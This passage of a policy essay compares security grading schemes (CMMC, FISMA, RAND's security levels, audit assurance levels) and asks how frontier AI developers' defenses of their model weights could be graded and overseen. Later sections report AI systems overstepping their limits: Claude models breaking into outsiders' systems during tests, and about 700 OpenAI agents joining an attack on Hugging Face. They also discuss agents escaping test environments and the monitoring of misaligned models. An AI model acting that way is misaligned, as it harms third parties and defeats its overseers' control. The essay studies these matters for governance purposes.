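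MORSE's score of -142 means it had lost 252 of the 313 points it could lose. The consultant found that it had implemented only 22% of the required controls, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. The absence of some of these controls could have allowed serious break-ins or the theft of defense information.

MORSE accepted these facts in the 2025 settlement. It told SecurityWeek that it had not committed fraud, that none of the government's data had been breached, and that an outside party had since validated a score of 110. The admitted facts do not prove that MORSE knew the score of 104 was wrong when it submitted it. But it left the score in place for 11 months after learning it was wrong, which is closer to documented manipulation than anything known about the FISMA ratings.

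The government learned of the case from a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and share any money recovered. Georgia Tech's research corporation also settled a whistleblower case in 2025, for $875,000. The government alleged that the corporation had submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, but no court ruled on the allegation.

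These cases cannot show how common inflated scores are. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors, which covers more companies but relies on self-reports. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissioned the survey in May 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average self-reported score | +33 | +51 |
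| Contractors extremely or very confident that their score was accurate | 89% | 65% |
| Contractors who felt completely prepared for certification | 1% | 1% |

Even the higher average is well below the 88 points needed for a conditional pass. The fall in confidence does not necessarily mean the scores became less accurate. Contractors expected outside assessments to begin that November, and preparing for them may have taught some companies how strictly an assessor would read the requirements. Cases like MORSE's may also have made them more cautious about endorsing their scores. CyberSheath has a commercial interest in contractors' doubts, but the survey still suggests that about a third of contractors would not strongly vouch for the score they had given the government.

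### Auditing the certifiers

Outside assessment helps only if the assessors are competent. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (January 2025) examined how 11 of the assessment firms were authorized. Each firm had to meet 12 requirements, such as passing a background check and a review of foreign ownership. The DoD and the Cyber AB had properly checked ten of the 12 requirements.

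The auditors found that the Cyber AB had authorized two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without checking that the person in charge of quality control was certified. It had not adequately verified that any of the 11 firms had both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead. The auditors blamed the Pentagon's CIO for having no process to check the Cyber AB's work. When the report came out, Pentagon officials had not agreed to satisfactory action on five of its ten recommendations.

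The auditors examined the firms' authorizations, not their assessments, so the audit does not show that these firms certified insecure companies. But it was useful because it found weaknesses before the program had certified many contractors. FISMA has no exact equivalent, because the peer reviews of IGs' audit offices don't check that everyone who grades cybersecurity holds a particular qualification.

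The supply of assessors was a bigger practical problem. By December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and there were 633 certified assessors. When the Pentagon wrote the rule, it estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside level 2 assessment. That is more than 800 assessments per firm every three years. GAO criticized the Pentagon for having no documented plan for a shortage. Officials replied that they could waive the assessments, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

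GAO also pointed out that CMMC still used the previous version of NIST's 110 requirements, although NIST had issued a new one in May 2024. Once the Pentagon adopts the new version, updating the assessors' training and exams could take up to a year.

### The suspension in 2026

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over three years. In the first phase, which began in November 2025, contractors mostly assessed themselves. The second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment a regular condition of contracts involving sensitive defense information.

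On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the program's second and later phases. According to the department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the program had created prohibitive costs and was driving innovative companies out of defense work. The department had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. A company may also have to buy new equipment or hire staff to pass.

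Contractors still have to protect the information and assess themselves. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the government will assess some of them directly, and the department can still require an outside assessment for a particular contract. The suspension did not change the security requirements, but it removed most of the planned independent checking. That is an odd part of the program to remove after MORSE, although it was the most expensive part for many small companies.

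A task force had 60 days to review the whole program. It included officials from the Small Business Administration and the White House, and the Pentagon's CIO, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish its report (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). The department received more than 1,100 written responses from industry. Davies said more than half supported the pause and some level of reform (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026).

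Davies also objected that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment describes a company only on the day of the check. She wanted something closer to continuous checking, and complained that CMMC ignored the machinery on manufacturers' production lines. The maturity processes that the Pentagon dropped in 2021 were meant to address part of her first objection by grading whether a company's practices would last.

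The program's defenders had a stake in it. The Cyber AB, whose main business is CMMC, supported cutting duplicate paperwork but called the program's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon CIO who had helped create CMMC, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged that it had not yet resolved this. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

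### RAND's security levels for AI developers

The best-known security scale for AI developers grades them by the kind of attacker they should be able to stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND. The scale focuses on theft of a model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

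According to the security company Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the team identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels, each matched to a kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker that the developer could probably stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
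| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

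*Securing AI Model Weights* expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, its highest security level. Even then, it says only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of the top-priority attacks by the most capable states.

A grade based on attackers indicates whom an organization could keep out, which the FISMA ratings do not. An agency at maturity level 4 might or might not be able to keep out Russian intelligence, whereas a developer that truly met SL5 would have a reasonable chance of doing so. However, it is hard to establish that a developer meets a level. RAND's report includes benchmarks for each level, such as strict limits on who can reach the weights, but it calls them preliminary, and matching defenses to attackers relies on expert estimates. A developer could carry out every measure for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal group that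 found a method nobody had considered.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the approach to the ideas and methods that developers use to build better models, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Such insights are harder to protect than weights, because someone can reveal an important idea in a short conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen. The report defines five "insight security levels", which are separate from the levels for weights but based on the same five kinds of attacker. A developer could therefore have a high level for its weights and a low one for its insights.

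*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's definition of the top level into requirements for AI data centers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. No official body awards the levels, because RAND did not design them as a certification scheme. In a separate study of security rules in fields such as nuclear power and health care, RAND treats requirements, verification and enforcement as different parts of a working system. The security levels mainly supply the requirements.

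### Assurance levels for AI audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions about a developer's safety and security. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

At level 1, auditors have limited time and access, as in the better outside evaluations that developers already commission. At higher levels, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. This level is meant to provide the degree of certainty that rival countries would want before relying on a treaty. The paper recommended level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers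 in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, because the top levels need methods that do not yet exist.

An assurance level measures how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how secure the company is. An audit could deserve a high assurance level for establishing with great confidence that a developer's defenses are poor. The scale is useful alongside another grade, such as a security level. For example, a company's own claim to be at SL3 carries very different assurance from the same rating by auditors who had full access for a year.

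CMMC has a simpler version of this idea, moving from self-assessment to assessment by a hired firm and then by the government as the information becomes more sensitive. The FISMA ratings have no separate grade for the strength of the evidence.

### What AI developers say about their own security

Developers publish some claims about their security, but they use different standards, and most of their detailed commitments date from 2025.

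| Developer | Public position | Tied to a RAND level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Announced in May 2025 that it had put its own "ASL-3" security standard in place, aimed at most attackers but not at the most sophisticated ones, such as states that single it out | No |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 in its September 2025 framework, depending on what a model can do | Yes, as a recommendation for each kind of model |
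| OpenAI | Requires "High" security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold | No |
| xAI | Stated in August 2025 that it could prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | No |

Anthropic and xAI each described who should fail to steal the weights, which is something like an attacker claim. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level on RAND's scale, which is different from stating that the company has reached it. OpenAI's framework lists kinds of control, including outside audits, so its standard is closer to a management scheme.

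Companies that write their own standards can also change them. Shortly before Anthropic announced that it met its ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed the change, which may have made the standard more realistic but also made it easier to meet. Similarly, DHS's rating rose after its IG stopped counting the Coast Guard.

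In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker described RAND's levels and then gave an estimate, remarking that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably move away from this. An informed outsider's estimate is better than nothing, but nobody can check it against published evidence.

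Outside auditors have certified Anthropic and OpenAI under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both companies also commission SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine a company's controls. These audits check how a company manages security, and a company can pass them without showing that it could stop any particular attacker. Customers usually have to agree to confidentiality before reading a SOC 2 report. No outside reviewer appears to have published a finding that a leading developer meets a given RAND level.

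### What the law requires

Two laws in force in 2026 require leading developers to protect their models or describe how they do so, but neither requires a grade.

| Law | Security duty | Outside security audit required? | Grade required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Protect the most capable general-purpose models, and the equipment they run on, to an "adequate" level | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the company secures unreleased model weights | No | No |

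The European duty has applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice published that July explains one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, though the code does not require a numbered level. The code lists outside security reviews among the ways to test whether the defenses work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code. Developers send their full security plans to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

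SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and puts more emphasis on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. A developer must publish its approach to security and to using outside assessors, but it need not hire any. The developer may remove details that would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets, as long as it describes the kind of information removed and explains why. FISMA similarly lets IGs withhold details, but they are reporting on an agency's security rather than their own.

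A developer that breaks its published framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations but does not give them a share of the penalty, whereas the False Claims Act gave the whistleblower at MORSE a share of the money recovered.

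## Would maturity ratings suit frontier AI developers?

A maturity rating could show whether an AI developer manages its security well, but not whether someone could steal its model weights. It would be useful as one part of a public report on the developer's security, but misleading if presented as the main measure of that security.

### The case for a grade

Outsiders have no common scale for comparing AI developers' security, because each company writes its own standard. A yearly grade on a single scale would let a customer or a senator compare companies and see which were improving. It would also reveal little that a thief could use, because a level 2 rating for incident response doesn't identify an account or unpatched machine to attack.

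Defenses decay without good management, and they probably decay faster at a developer that hires hundreds of people and opens new data centers in a year. A maturity scale assesses management directly, but a break-in test may miss it.

Some politicians argue more broadly for outside checks. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. Senator Adam Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them. Neither proposed a maturity grade. The debate over outside checks has mostly concerned how AI models behave, and few people seem to have argued publicly for or against grading developers'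 defenses against theft, but such grading raises much the same questions about independence and secrecy.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, warned that comparable reports and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. This objection applies to any common yardstick, but it is less of a problem for security than for the behavior of AI models, because auditors have long experience checking logins, inventories and patching. Still, shared questions do not guarantee comparable results. The IGs for Energy and Treasury gave their departments identical maturity levels but opposite verdicts.

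### What should the grade measure?

The most serious loss for a developer is the theft of its model weights. The developer can't recall a stolen copy or add new safeguards to it, and the thief may work for a state that can spend years searching for a single weak point.

Suppose evaluators grade two developers in ten areas. Developer A is at level 4 in nine of them, including patching and incident response, but at level 1 in controlling who can copy its model weights. Its average is (9 × 4 + 1) ÷ 10, or 3.7. Developer B is at level 3 in all ten, so its average is 3.

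| Way of reporting the result | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Most frequent level | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest level | 1 | 3 |
| Could it stop a cybercrime group? | Doubtful | Unknown without further evidence |

A's average is well ahead and would round to level 4 overall, but a thief would probably prefer to attack A. A also has no special reason under the average to fix its worst problem, because raising its control of the weights from level 1 to level 2 would bring the average to 3.8, the same as raising its recovery plans from level 4 to level 5.

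If evaluators reported the lowest level, A would stay at level 1 until it controlled access to the weights, whatever progress it made elsewhere. A company with one serious gap would get the same result as a company with ten. The result would also depend on how finely the evaluators divide the subject, because a company graded in 50 small areas is more likely to get a 1 somewhere. One strict or mistaken grade, such as OPM's level 1 for secure settings, could determine the overall rating.

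Evaluators could clearly improve on the federal scoring method by publishing the average but capping the overall level at the company's level for protecting the weights. Developer A would then be at level 1 overall, and readers could still see that it did well elsewhere. But this would not change what the levels measure, and a developer at level 4 for protecting its weights could still lose them to a foreign intelligence service.

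A pass against a named class of attacker, as in RAND's security levels, is closer to what outsiders want to know, but it is hard to prove. A developer that such an attacker could breach half the time would still have an even chance of passing a single realistic test. Fourteen independent attempts would all have to fail before evaluators could be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of success was below 20%. Nobody can stage even one realistic test of the largest operation RAND considers, so a pass against attackers like that would be an expert judgment based on smaller tests and the design of the defenses, and evaluators should present it as one.

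A developer could reasonably report the attacker class first, then the maturity levels for the few areas that protect the weights. An average over all ten areas would add little. The attacker class would describe how strong the defenses were when the evaluators examined them, and the maturity levels would give some idea of whether the defenses would stay that strong.

### Who would give the grade?

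A private company has no inspector general, so someone else would have to do the rating.

| Evaluator | Example | Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government evaluator inside the company | Draft of the SAFE AI Act | Probably the government | The law can guarantee access | Political pressure |
| Hired auditor | White House accord with six companies | The company | Companies can start without a new law | The auditor wants to be hired again |
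| Outside evaluator given access | METR at Anthropic | Donors and governments | No fee from the company | The company can end the arrangement |

#### A government evaluator

Jacobs and her colleagues Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, are drafting the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations for testing. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

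The SAFE evaluators' main job would be to test models. Grading the defenses around the weights would be an extra task, but they would be well placed to do it because they would already be working inside the company. The company would not pay them, and intelligence agencies could tell them more about how states break in than most private auditors know.

Government evaluators have weaknesses too. A President can pressure officials, and the mass dismissal of IGs in 2025 showed how little protection even a watchdog may have. The government would also have to guard its evaluators' notes on the weak points of several AI developers. These would be a valuable target, and Russian and Chinese hackers have both broken into the Commerce Department. Evaluators could reduce this danger by keeping the notes on each developer's own equipment.

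Attackers also target private evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two incidents in a security update that August (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believed that neither group had obtained sensitive information.

#### A hired auditor

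In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the accord self-regulation. It had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

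Under these deadlines, an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit. Because the standards are internal to each company, six good audits could still be hard to compare.

Paying for an audit also gives a company influence over it. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would stop a company from paying more for a better result, but a lenient auditor would still have a better chance of getting next year's contract, as in CMMC. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by choosing each company's auditor and changing it every few years.

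#### An outside evaluator with access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to an employee's, along with company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can study the private evidence and publish their conclusions. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR and that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

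Evaluators can lose independence for reasons other than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR shares a research center with some of them. It also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

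There is some evidence that outside evaluators help anyway. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed others that belonged in the search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic might not have found them then if it had not been preparing that material.

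Access can mean different things at different companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR's expertise is in what models can do and how they behave. Judging whether a spy could copy the weights from a data center requires other skills, so a single evaluator probably could not assess both the models and their security.

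The evaluator's legal position probably matters more than whether it is public or private. To be as independent as an IG, it would need a legal right of access, and the company should not be able to choose or dismiss it. Government staff or a nonprofit appointed by a regulator could meet these conditions.

### What could the public read?

A public grade would affect AI developers more than federal agencies, because customers can leave a company that gets a low grade. That would give managers a strong reason to improve, but also a reason to pressure the evaluator. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has been planning to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a grade that moved the share price by 1% would change the company's value by $20 billion.

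Attackers could also learn more from developers' grades than from federal agencies' ratings. Most large agencies have had poor ratings, so a poor rating hardly singles one out, but a single low grade among six developers would stand out. Removing the names, as CIGIE did, would not work well for six companies that journalists follow closely. Evaluators could instead give a developer a few months to fix a serious weakness before they publish its grade.

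The harder problem is that the evidence behind a grade may have to stay secret. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what can happen when it does. They covered what Anthropic's models might do and how well the company monitored them, but did not grade its defenses against theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the security of model weights among several safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend.

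Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone with only the public report and the word "low" would have thought too highly of that monitoring.

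Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the limits of their review, so readers can decide how much to trust its verdict. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had much more access for its next review, published on 5 November, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A single risk grade could not have expressed both points. METR also published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models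 were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's redaction rules are more specific than FISMA's, which do not list what counts as sensitive. The company cannot veto what its METR team publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

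Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators publish only an overall judgment, outsiders can't tell whether they did a good job. A company could then choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

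Cotra was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, where scientists have no settled methods and need one another's data. Her argument applies less fully to theft, because detailed evidence about a company's defenses would help a thief, and experts know more about how to test those defenses. But evaluators can describe how they tested a company without describing the flaws they found. The EPA's IG did something similar by showing which level 4 grades came from new tests and which from the previous year's results.

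### Can a yearly grade keep up?

A yearly grade may already be out of date by the time it is published. METR assessed the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, but its two reviews came out about 14 and 16 weeks later. EPA's 2025 findings took almost a year to reach the public. In that time an AI developer could train a much more capable model, move it to new data centers and give thousands of people access to it.

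A supporter could reply that a company's security practices change more slowly than its models. Login systems, inventories and the people who run them often last for years, so a yearly check is reasonable. But a new model can make the same defenses inadequate because it is more dangerous or more valuable to a thief. Evaluators could keep the yearly check of management and reassess the attacker class whenever a model passes a set level of capability or the company moves the model's weights.

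The federal questions also leave out the threat from an AI developer's own agents. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 OpenAI agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some existing questions would still be useful, since an agent with a powerful account resembles an employee with one, and good logs can record the actions of both. But the federal metrics do not cover whether an agent can leave its test environment, or whether agents can persuade or trick one another into breaking rules.

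OMB adds questions about new threats slowly, as it did with supply-chain risk. Evaluators of AI companies would have to add them within months, which would make grades harder to compare from year to year. They could keep a small, fixed set of core questions, as OMB does, and report results on new subjects separately.

Someone also has to decide what counts as part of the company. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A developer may also keep copies of its weights with a cloud provider. If the rating covered only the developer's own offices, moving weights to the cloud could raise it, much as DHS's ratings rose when its IG left out the Coast Guard. The evaluation should cover every place where someone could copy the weights, including sites the developer doesn't own.

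### Who must act on a low grade?

A low grade for an AI developer could be as easy to ignore as a poor FISMA rating unless someone had a duty to act on it.

| Scheme | Who could act | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | An independent committee of the company's board | Review whether the company is complying |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government | Block a model that poses an imminent risk of severe harm |
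| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, but not enforce federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse to approve a model's release |
| Draft of the SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary and other officials | Block models, impose civil penalties, limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these schemes grades security maturity, and a bad grade alone would not trigger most of these powers. Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and likely to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Poor control of the model weights could lead to such a disaster, but an official could seldom show that the disaster was imminent.

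Blocking a release is also a poor remedy for weak security, because the weights are already on the company's servers, where a thief could copy them whether or not the public can use the model. A regulator would have to act earlier, for example by requiring better defenses before the company trains a more capable model. The SAFE draft comes closest because it would allow limits on the growth of capabilities and on what goes into developing a model. But it is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

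Evaluators can have some influence without legal power. METR (2026) reviewed a February report by Anthropic on the risk that one of its models would sabotage people's work, then received a revised version in March and expected the company to publish similar changes. In May, METR judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and again expected the public version to change (METR, 2026). But revising a report costs much less than rebuilding a data center's defenses, so these cases don't show that a company would make an expensive change in response to a review.

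Serious consequences make false claims more tempting. A company that could lose billions of dollars over one level would fight hard for that level, and some defense contractors submitted false scores when much less was at stake. But without consequences, a company could ignore the grade. A sensible compromise would give a developer a short deadline to fix a serious weakness, have the evaluator test the repair, and require the company to restrict access to its most capable models until the repair passes. A low grade for a less urgent problem, such as an outdated security plan, should not stop the company's work.

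### What a useful public statement would contain

A short statement from the evaluator would inform the public better than a number between 1 and 5. METR's reports already contain parts of such a statement. For example, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk from AI agents inside four developers, gives the exact month it assessed and states whether any redacted information was important to its conclusions. The table adapts this approach to the theft of model weights, with entries for a fictional developer.

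| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Every place that holds the weights of the company's three most capable models, including two rented data centers; no other systems | The company could otherwise leave out a weak site |
| Date | The evaluators worked from 1 March to 30 April 2027; they will reassess after a year, or sooner if the company trains a much more capable model | Readers can tell when the result is out of date |
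| Attacker class | A criminal group with ten experts, several months and $1 million would probably fail to copy the weights; the evaluators reached no conclusion about states | A management grade does not show who could break in |
| Tests done | Two teams tried to steal the weights for six weeks each; one got into an employee's laptop, but neither reached the weights | Readers can distinguish a real test from a review of documents |
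| Evaluator's access | Eight people had the same access as the company's security staff; a regulator chose and paid them, and the company could not veto the report | Readers can judge how independent and thorough the evaluators were |
| What was withheld | Details of two weaknesses until the company fixes them; one of them made the evaluators less confident in their conclusion | Readers know that the public evidence looks better than the full evidence |

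The evaluators could add maturity levels for the areas that protect the weights and show the lowest one clearly. Journalists would still shorten the statement to a headline, and the attacker class would make a better headline than an average. Readers can easily understand "Could probably stop criminals, but untested against states" and are unlikely to mistake it for a general certificate of good security.

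The evaluators should write the entry on withheld information themselves. The company knows exactly what it asked them to remove, but it has the strongest reason to make the missing material sound unimportant.
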